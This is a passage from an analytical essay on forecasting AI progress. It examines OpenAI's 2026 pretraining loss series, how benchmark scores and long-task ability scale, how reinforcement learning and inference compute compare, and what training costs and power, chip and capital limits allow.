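OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. Pachocki adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. In *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI employees credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But pretraining specialists said they had developed some solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,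 and one said the agent had suggested important ideas.

This is a company's account of its own work, and the pace could change again. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, similar to what happened when OpenAI gave its models open problems in mathematics. He concedes that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. This seriously weakens the analogy, because a new training method, unlike a proof, has to be tested with a training run.

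Broader measures of capability have not sped up nearly as much. The iXBT article reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024. Comparing the two could miss some acceleration, because they come from different versions of the index and OpenAI's period includes several months before the break, but there is no sign of a sevenfold change. One possible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning drove most of the gains in 2025 and better pretraining took over part of that role in 2026. Another is that the loss series exaggerates the change.

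### Could the measurement be at fault?

Toby Ord, whose essay criticised the logarithmic axes of scaling plots, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely, and notes that OpenAI admits the held-out data set is small.

A small test set makes each value less certain, but random error is unlikely to produce the whole pattern. All the models are tested on the same code, so an unusually hard or easy sample shifts their scores in the same direction, and the shift largely cancels out when we compare them. A bias that favours newer models is more worrying. If OpenAI took its snapshot recently, the code may use software libraries that did not exist when it trained GPT-4. Newer models could have learned about those libraries from public code and would predict the snapshot better for that reason alone.

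The mix of training data could have a similar effect. Raschka mentions the share of code as one of the unglamorous choices that may still bring gains. A developer who replaces other text with code will usually get a model that predicts code better, even if it improves little elsewhere. Pachocki accepts that GPT-2's and GPT-3's scores on code are a poor guide to their general abilities, given what OpenAI trained them on. The same caution applies to a smaller shift in the mix between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. A second series on ordinary prose would help a great deal.

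A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may also have distorted the series. OpenAI used cl100k for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then moved to o200k. OpenAI's *gpt-oss*, the documentation for two of its open-weight models, confirms that GPT-4o and o4-mini use o200k. thezvi passes on a concern that the published series may not correct for the switch.

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how many tokens the text contains. If the new tokenizer splits the test code into 5 per cent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the code exactly as well as before has the same total error spread over fewer tokens, and its score rises from 0.91 to about 0.96. That rise is enough to cancel out more than two years of progress at the slow rate. An uncorrected switch would therefore hide real improvement after GPT-4 and make the flat stretch look flatter than it was. It could not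 explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again, to one that splits code into more tokens.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, suggests reporting bits per byte in future. This measure divides the total error by the amount of text, so it doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Microsoft's result is already directly comparable with OpenAI's because both used the same test data and tokenizer.

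The MAI-2 Base result is also the best available evidence against a leak. If OpenAI's newer models scored well because company code had slipped into their training data, a model from another developer should do noticeably worse, but MAI-2 Base roughly matched GPT-5.6 Sol. This evidence is imperfect because Microsoft measured its own model and has worked closely with OpenAI for years. One model's result is also not enough to confirm the date or size of the break.

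Anthropic has since published a series of its own. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) shows pretraining loss falling over time at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling law and now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, though he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. A second company's curve makes it less likely that the general decline is a quirk of OpenAI's code. But the levels of the two curves aren't comparable, because developers use different tokenizers and training data mixtures.

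Together, these checks make it likely that OpenAI's base models improved a lot in 2026. The factor of seven is much less certain, because an uncorrected tokenizer switch would have made the first line less steep, and a change in the data mix could have made the second steeper.

### Loss against date, without compute

Plotting loss against date doesn't test the scaling law, even if loss is measured perfectly, because the law predicts loss from parameters, tokens and a particular training recipe. A fall in loss of 0.15 could be far better than the law implies if compute tripled, but worse if compute grew a hundredfold. Raschka says he would love to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

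We can at least work out what each pace would require. If effective compute (actual compute times the efficiency of the recipe) grows by a factor g each year, the formula implies that

yearly fall in loss ≈ p · (L − E) · ln g

where p is the exponent for compute, L the current loss and E the irreducible loss. The table below uses p = 0.178, with L = 0.90 for the slow period and 0.83 for the fast one. The exponent comes from Chinchilla's training runs, which used different text and older methods, so the results are only rough guides. Since nobody knows E for OpenAI's data, the table tries several values.

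| Assumed E | Yearly growth in effective compute before the break | Yearly growth after the break | Increase needed to go from 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1-fold | 2.9-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.2-fold | 5.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 14-fold | 5.8-fold |
| 0.6 | 1.5-fold | 45-fold | 25-fold |

Epoch AI puts yearly growth at a factor of 5 for training costs and 2.8 for algorithmic progress. If compute grew in line with spending, effective compute would grow about 14-fold a year. That matches the pace after the break when E is 0.5. The pace in the slow period is far slower in every row.

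On these assumptions, the surprising years are those before 2026. The acceleration could be OpenAI's return to a trend it left when it chose smaller base models. If E is 0.6, the fall in 2026 is much faster than the usual growth in compute and methods would produce. If E is close to zero, it is slower. The published series doesn't show which case is right, so it neither confirms nor refutes the curve.

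Pachocki warns that as the loss approaches its floor, E, further falls will look smaller on the chart, although he expects each to bring a larger gain in intelligence. A flatter line in 2027 could therefore mean that OpenAI had slowed its spending, that its methods had stopped improving, or that little reducible loss remained.

The series leaves returns per dollar just as uncertain. OpenAI credits both research and compute for the fall, but a forecaster needs to separate their effects. If larger runs produced most of the fall, OpenAI paid a steeply rising price for it, as the law implies, whereas if better training methods did, improvements may have become cheaper. An METR employee, posting in a personal capacity and quoted by thezvi, believes that efficiency gains account for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. That would favour the second explanation, but the compute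 figures that could be used to test this are not public.

OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the training compute, parameters and tokens for each base model, and saying which ones continued the training of an earlier model. It would help even more if OpenAI trained small models of several sizes with the GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 recipes at equal compute, to estimate how much of the fall came from better methods.

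The answer affects how much the next improvement will cost. With E at 0.5, moving from 0.76 to 0.69 takes 5.8 times the effective compute. Without better methods, a developer would need a run 5.8 times as large, but if methods improved by a factor of 2.8 in the meantime, a run about twice as large would be enough. Developing better methods also costs money. According to the iXBT article, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of AI agents a day in October 2026, at OpenAI's customer prices, up from $1,500 in September.

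## How much capability does further scaling buy?

Customers pay for what a model can do, and pretraining loss measures that only indirectly. Loss is averaged over tokens, so a better prediction of a comma lowers it as much as an equal improvement on the digit that decides a calculation. To estimate what a larger training run would add, a forecaster needs a curve relating loss to task success as well as the one relating compute to loss. Reinforcement learning and inference compute need their own curves, because pretraining loss doesn't capture the effects of either.

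### From loss to benchmark scores

Forecasters usually work in two steps. They predict the loss from compute, then use smaller models to fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve from loss to the score on a benchmark:

score = c + (m − c) / (1 + e^(k(L − L₀)))

Here c is the score from guessing, m is the highest attainable score, L₀ is the loss at which a model scores halfway between c and m, and k is the steepness of the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this method assumes that the average loss is enough to predict every score and that the relationship has this shape.

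The first assumption works best for models trained on the same data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that loss then corresponds to capability even if developers change the model's size, design or tokenizer. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models of 14 million to 600 million parameters fell on a single curve for each task, whether they trained on repeated or paraphrased text. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) mentions an experiment in which models with identical pretraining loss differed substantially on tasks. So although Microsoft's MAI-2 Base roughly matches the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's code, the two may not be equally capable.

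The second step can also magnify errors from the first. Suppose a test score rises along an S-curve from 20 to 80 per cent as the loss falls from 1.974 to 1.863, the drop that the corrected Chinchilla fit predicts for a thousandfold increase in compute. The two alternative versions of that fit, each one standard error away, predict final losses of 1.843 and 1.885, which correspond to scores of 87 and 70 per cent on the same curve. A difference of 0.042 in loss, which is hard to see on most charts, becomes a difference of 17 percentage points in the score.

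Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, avoided this problem by leaving out loss altogether. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted the score Q on each of 12 benchmarks directly to compute:

−ln Q = A/C^α

For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero. If α is 0.3 on some benchmark, each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q, so a score of 50 per cent rises to 71, then 84, then 92 per cent with successive increases. The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the results of runs up to 6.7 times as large. The direct formula missed by 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method.

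That result is good, but the extrapolation was short. A developer planning a run a hundred times larger than any before it would have to extrapolate much further, as OpenAI did in 2023 when it forecast GPT-4's coding score across a thousandfold gap. Krajewski and colleagues also kept the data mixture almost constant. Models they trained on general web text alone did no better than chance on code and mathematics.

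In less controlled conditions, predictions often fail. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the others, scores jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got worse with scale, were too noisy, or showed no trend. On the question-answering task CoQA, which of two training datasets looked better also depended on whether the researchers measured loss on web text or program code. That is another reason for caution about OpenAI's code-only series.

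The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues chose popular benchmarks, used one training recipe and dropped runs that scored less than five points above chance. Some of the irregular tasks may have needed a wider range of models. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend among models with similar losses, but a trend became clearer across a broader range. A mapping therefore deserves some trust when models already score well above chance, but it can't be fitted for an ability that no model has yet shown.

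### Fits across thousands of released models

Neither approach covers training after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning, which can change a base model's scores a great deal. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, measured the combined result of pretraining and this later training. They took about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and evaluated another 2,400 themselves, with releases from 2022 to March 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they plotted the finished models' scores against the pretraining compute of their base models and fitted an S-curve that 98 per cent of the models should fall below.

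The 98 per cent curve is meant to show what a competent developer can reach at each level of compute without luck or cheating. The best score at each level might not show this, because a single odd model can set it. For example, one model built on the smallest Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83 per cent on a set of reasoning tasks, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36 per cent.

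At 10^24 FLOP, the curves give scores of 83 per cent for following instructions, 54 per cent for the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark and 42 per cent for graduate-level science questions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether such curves hold over time by dividing the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitting the curve to one period and checking it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent.

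This sounds more precise than it is, because at most 100 per cent of models can lie below a curve, so even a curve that is far too high misses the 98 per cent target by only two points. A stricter measure of error, which also counts how far the scores lie from the curve, was about a fifth lower for the S-curve than for a flat ceiling that ignored compute. Compute therefore helped, but other differences between models mattered a lot.

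The method failed most clearly on mathematics, where new models beat the old curve more often than expected. In a separate fit that used model size and release date, the attainable maths score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 per cent for the earliest releases to 94 per cent for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, it rose only from 15 to 52 per cent, and larger models kept their advantage. Part of the gain still comes from scaling, because developers have trained newer small models on far more text, but it would have been a serious mistake to treat the early maths curve as a limit.

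Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only at levels of compute that both periods covered. Their method can therefore help a developer estimate what the next generation of models will achieve at a familiar scale. It has not been tested on the question that matters most here, which is how much capability a training run larger than any before it would add.

### Small gains in accuracy and long tasks

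Benchmark scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so they have to flatten eventually, even if the models keep becoming more useful. Long tasks show why. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent and one mistake ruins the task. The model then completes n steps with probability p^n. Setting that equal to a required success rate s gives

n = ln s / ln p

If a model has a 99 per cent chance of completing each step correctly, it completes tasks of about 69 steps half the time. At 99.5 per cent, it completes tasks of about 138 steps half the time, so an increase of half a percentage point doubles the task length.

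| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed nine times in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 95% | 14 | 2 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 21 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. When p is close to 1, halving the error rate doubles the length of task a model can complete, even though p barely changes.

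Doubling the task length could still take a lot of compute. If the error rate per step fell as slowly with compute as the reducible loss does in the corrected Chinchilla fit, each doubling would take about 50 times as much compute as the one before. Even if effective compute grew 14-fold a year, task length would grow only about 1.6-fold a year. When Sinha and colleagues wrote, METR had measured much faster growth on software tasks, with task length doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3-fold a year. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably explain much of the gap.

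Sinha and colleagues also tested whether larger models stay accurate for more turns. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own. They used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, and told them to answer without writing out their reasoning.

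All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 per cent accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, a difference that a one-step test would have missed. The researchers had at most four sizes from each model family, so they chose not to fit a scaling law.

### Where independence fails

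Each model's accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. If it had stayed at its first-turn level, the model would have lasted much longer. To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers in the conversation. Even when all of those answers were correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of a conversation reduces accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further when they inserted wrong answers. They call this further effect self-conditioning, meaning that a model is more likely to make mistakes when the conversation already contains its own errors.

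Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed almost perfectly accurate over 100 turns when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show this effect, called self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Self-conditioning doesn't directly affect the formula's task length, because the formula already counts the first mistake as a failure. It matters more in ordinary work, where an agent can often correct its errors. If an agent with 99 per cent accuracy catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9 per cent and its task length from 69 steps to 693. It loses some of that benefit if its earlier mistakes lead it to make more.

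Steps also vary in difficulty. Suppose the success rate per step is 99.9 per cent in half of all tasks and 98.1 per cent in the other half. The average is still 99 per cent, but the model now completes about 115 steps half the time, because it can go much longer without failing on the easier tasks. Variation can also hurt. If a task includes one step that the model can never do, greater reliability on the other steps won't help it finish. A forecaster should therefore treat the formula as an illustration of why small gains can matter, and measure performance on long tasks directly where possible.

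### Reinforcement learning as a second curve

Reasoning made a much larger difference than model size in Sinha and colleagues' test of how many steps a model could do in one turn. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, managed no more than six steps. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, reached 2,176 steps at 80 per cent accuracy.

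Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on finding out how such gains grow with compute. They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems with checkable answers, and held back 1,000 problems for testing. Their formula for the share of attempts that succeed is

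R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate before this training, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In one of their comparisons B was about 2, which means that three times C_mid brings 90 per cent of the possible gain and doubling that compute adds only 7 percentage points.

The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted the run's course up to 100,000. The prediction is impressive, but it extends only to twice the compute used for the fit, and the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems.

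The ceiling also depends on the training methods. In an early version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Larger batches and longer reasoning also raised it, though they slowed progress at first. Other choices, such as how to rescale the rewards, mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. A much larger mixture-of-experts model had a higher ceiling and outperformed the small model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore complement each other, and a plateau in one run may disappear when a developer changes the base model or the training tasks.

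### Ord's case against reinforcement learning

Toby Ord thinks reinforcement learning improves models very little for the compute it uses. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, over a hundredfold range of compute. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times as much reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

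Later models fit the pattern. OpenAI's chart for o1 and its successor, o3, shows a rise from about 26 to 88 per cent over a ten-thousandfold increase. o3 was trained with about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and reached the same scores using about a third of the tokens. Ord concludes that ten times as much reinforcement learning helps about as much as three times as much inference.

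He then compares both with pretraining. Two earlier studies suggest that matching the gain from one GPT generation, a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, takes about a thousand times as much inference compute.

| Type of compute | Increase that matches one GPT generation, by Ord's estimate | When the developer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100-fold | Once |
| Inference | 1,000-fold | With every use |
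| Reinforcement learning | 1,000,000-fold | Once |

Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because developers had used so little of it. If it starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only about 9 per cent. Once it equals pretraining, which xAI's charts suggest happened with Grok 4 in July 2025, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected one more cheap tenfold increase in the original version of his essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). The later version allows for a tenfold or hundredfold increase.

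Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence is too weak to support such firm numbers. It objects that o1's charts had only a few points and no numbers on their compute axes. Ord's later version partly answers this with a labelled copy of the charts, which confirms the hundredfold range, though OpenAI still hasn't disclosed the absolute amounts of compute. Epoch AI's stronger objection is that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the cost, and that methods have probably improved a lot since. Khatri and colleagues' recipe, for example, gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as an older method, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

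The millionfold estimate is the weakest part of Ord's case. It multiplies a slope read off a few charts by a conversion between training and inference that comes partly from research on board games. It also assumes that the base model stays the same, but Khatri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning is far more productive with a better base model. When Ord wrote that AI companies might be losing the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence, he assumed that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's losses for 2026 suggest otherwise.

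His simpler point about cost still holds despite these objections. A reinforcement learning budget is easy to multiply by ten while it is small, but this gets harder as it approaches the budget for pretraining, the largest expense. Progress from reinforcement learning could therefore slow as its budget grows, unless the methods keep getting better.

### Inference and its recurring cost

Performance improves faster with inference compute in Ord's comparison, but that compute adds a cost each time the model is used. In an earlier analysis of one of Anthropic's models, he found that most of the gain from reasoning came from chains of thought about 30 times as long. The reasoning training may have added only about 1 per cent to the model's one-off cost.

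By Ord's exchange rate, ten times the reinforcement learning gives about the same gain as three times the inference. Suppose a developer has spent T on training, half of it on reinforcement learning, and expects to spend D on inference over the model's life. Ten times the reinforcement learning would cost an extra 4.5T, and three times the inference would cost an extra 2D, so more training is cheaper only if D is more than 2.25 times T. That could well be true of a widely used model, which makes large reinforcement learning runs look more sensible than they do from the slopes alone. Inference still has the advantage that customers can pay for it question by question.

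Epoch AI accepts that reinforcement learning improves models largely by making their outputs longer, and that this adds a cost each time a model is used, but argues that the cost falls quickly. It very roughly estimates that the price of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, because smaller models learn to imitate larger ones, models reason more concisely, and chips and software improve. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27 per cent in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score in December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the price fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold a year.

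At Epoch AI's rates, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost between $500 and $2,000 in two years. Epoch AI acknowledges that the trend may look better on benchmarks than in practice, because small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on tests but tend to be less reliable elsewhere. Models below a certain size probably can't do demanding work at all.

Ord and Epoch AI are partly describing different things, since Epoch AI tracks the price of a fixed ability, while Ord is concerned with the newest abilities, which are expensive when they first appear. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen very quickly, but that much of the progress in top scores has depended on more expensive models. A developer at the frontier may therefore face high inference costs every year, even as the previous year's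 abilities get cheaper.

Those costs are less of a problem if the model is using the extra tokens to do larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from spending more because the task is larger. A model that does a week's work should use more compute than one that does an hour's, just as a person would be paid more. In another post, Redwood Research estimates that frontier models cost about 3 per cent as much as human labour on the longest tasks they can complete half the time, and that this share has not risen as the tasks have grown. The gap is wide enough to cover many failed attempts and a lot of human checking, so inference costs alone are unlikely to make such work uneconomic soon.

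Prices could still rise if demand outgrows the supply of chips. In a later analysis, Epoch AI warns that a compute shortage is likely if current trends continue, especially for agents that work through very long texts. It expects the best models to become more expensive to use and most users to move to smaller ones.

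## How long can spending on training keep growing?

A chip shortage would make both training and using models more expensive. How much further spending can grow depends partly on what a training run costs today. Published figures for the same model can differ by a factor of twenty because they include different expenses.

### What a training run costs

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, put the cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, but they estimate that the hardware cost about $800 million to buy. The lower figure charges the run only for electricity and for the value that the hardware lost during training. Chips lose value because better ones keep arriving, by about 28 per cent a year on the researchers' assumption. For a short run, this comes to roughly

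hardware cost of the run ≈ value of the hardware × 0.32 × length of the run in years

The rate is 0.32 because the value falls fastest at the start of the year. By this formula, a 90-day run on a cluster worth $600 million costs a little under $50 million. After the run, the owner can use the same chips for another model or for customers. So $40 million is the better figure for deciding whether a run like GPT-4's pays. The $800 million is the capital somebody had to raise before the run could start.

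Developers can also rent chips instead of buying them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). An H100, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit of compute, rented for about $2 an hour in 2024, or $17,500 for a full year. *Slowdown After 2028* puts the full cost of building a cluster at about $45,000 per H100. A cloud company therefore needs more than two and a half years of constant rental to recover that cost, which is a good reason to want a long contract before it builds. When Cottier and colleagues used public rental prices instead of hardware costs, their estimates of training costs were about twice as high on average.

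In the researchers' data, AI chips account for 44 per cent of the average run's hardware and energy cost, the rest of the servers for 29 per cent, the network between them for 17 per cent and energy for 9 per cent. For four models, including GPT-4, the researchers also counted staff and all the compute used in development, including experiments and failed runs. Staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of that total, including the company shares they received. The researchers estimate that development takes between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of the final run, which raises GPT-4's hardware cost to about $90 million. They left out the cost of data-centre buildings and of buying training data.

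Across 41 frontier models released up to the end of 2023, the cost of the final training run grew 2.4-fold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 2.0 to 2.9. At that rate, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Raffel cites much faster growth in costs, at fivefold a year, which is closer to the growth in training compute that Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts at four- to fivefold a year. Cost rises more slowly than compute because a dollar buys more computation each year.

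### The final run is a small part of the bill

OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that only 9.6 per cent of it paid for the final training runs of released models. The rest went on test runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

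Both numbers are rough. The $5 billion comes from investor documents dated September 2024, which included a projection for the last quarter. They listed $3 billion for training and a $1 billion charge for research compute spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed that this charge covered half of the year's research compute, so it counted $2 billion. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. The low values give about $130 million and the high values about $1.2 billion. Middle values give between $400 million and $500 million, which would be most of what OpenAI spent on final runs that year.

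Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs made up 22.6 per cent of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models. We might expect companies that follow the leaders to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can skip many experiments. But three companies are too few to confirm this.

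The cost of the next step up in scale depends on why the share is so low. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the final run, a developer that spends $1 billion more on the run also has to spend about $9 billion more on the rest of its research compute. If most of the research would go ahead anyway, the developer could make the run several times larger with only a modest increase in its total budget. A single year's figures aren't enough to tell which is the case.

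The best public evidence for 2026 comes from Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of the year, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. If final runs took between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of that $5.93 billion, as at the other three companies, they cost between $0.6 billion and $1.3 billion in six months. This range is only illustrative. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed models is limited after early 2025, and there appears to be no outside estimate for the final run of any closed model released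 in 2026.

### Power, chips and latency

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could physically keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, would probably be feasible by then. It only briefly discussed the separate question of whether anyone would find it worthwhile to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to reach that scale.

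| Constraint | Supply or limit expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1–5 gigawatts (GW) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked US sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | Text, images, video and audio | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Latency | Delays in existing types of hardware | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

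Latency is the time spent waiting for one operation to finish before the next can start. A model's layers run in sequence, and so do its training steps, so each step takes some minimum time however many chips the developer has. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text helps little.

Epoch AI expected power to run short first. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s. At 1,700 watts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, this took 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would take 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient by 2030, simpler 8-bit arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. Epoch AI thought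 the best-supplied US company could probably get 8 gigawatts.

The power forecast now looks too cautious. It projected that US data centre capacity for AI would grow by about 47 per cent a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023. OpenAI's capacity alone roughly tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 GW to 0.6 GW and then to 1.9 GW, and the company internally forecasts a low double-digit number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, half of it would already supply the 6 GW, though with less efficient chips than those expected for 2030.

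Companies have been willing to spend. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts more than $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 per cent on a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year, though not all of it on AI. There are signs of strain. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies delivered data-centre capacity late, and by May 2026 the price of renting chips had risen by about 30 per cent.

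It is harder to check whether training runs have kept growing fourfold a year. At that rate, they would grow from GPT-4's size to about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, could support a run of that size in 2026. But a developer may choose a smaller run than its hardware allows, as OpenAI probably did with GPT-5. Epoch AI notes that training compute grew more slowly after GPT-4.5 while companies kept building data centres, which left more room for a large run later.

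### Larger projects take longer to build

Epoch AI later estimated that developers have to wait about a year longer for compute with each tenfold increase in investment.

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | Half a year |
| About $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
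| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| About $30 billion | A major upgrade of a chip factory | 2 years |
| About $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Longer waits slow investment because investors prefer to see the return on one step before paying for the next. At the time of Epoch AI's analysis, OpenAI's compute was worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, a rate that would bring it to $1 trillion around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer waits to delay this until around 2035, but it accepts that the delay could be shorter. The first part of xAI's Colossus data centre, for instance, took only 122 days to build.

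Spending has not slowed. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, and Anthropic's bill almost quadrupled. But the companies made the decisions behind these payments earlier. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so if its investors lost confidence at the end of 2026, its supply of compute might keep growing until late 2027 or 2028. New orders would therefore give forecasters an earlier warning than current spending.

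Forlini (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute, while Tom's Hardware puts the total at about $800 billion. Tom's Hardware also estimates that the five largest contracts would cost $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. That is nearly six times what Anthropic was paying for compute in early 2026 and more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue. These contracts make further growth in spending likely in 2027, but Anthropic will need much higher revenue or new investors to pay for all of them.

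### Taking a larger share of the world's compute

A developer can avoid some of the wait by taking over chips that already exist. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Such deals let the leading developers grow faster than the chip industry until they are using most of its output.

In May 2026 Epoch AI worked out how long this could last. It supposed that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20 per cent of the world's AI compute. OpenAI had quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both rates continue, the two companies' share after t years is

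20% × (4/3)^t

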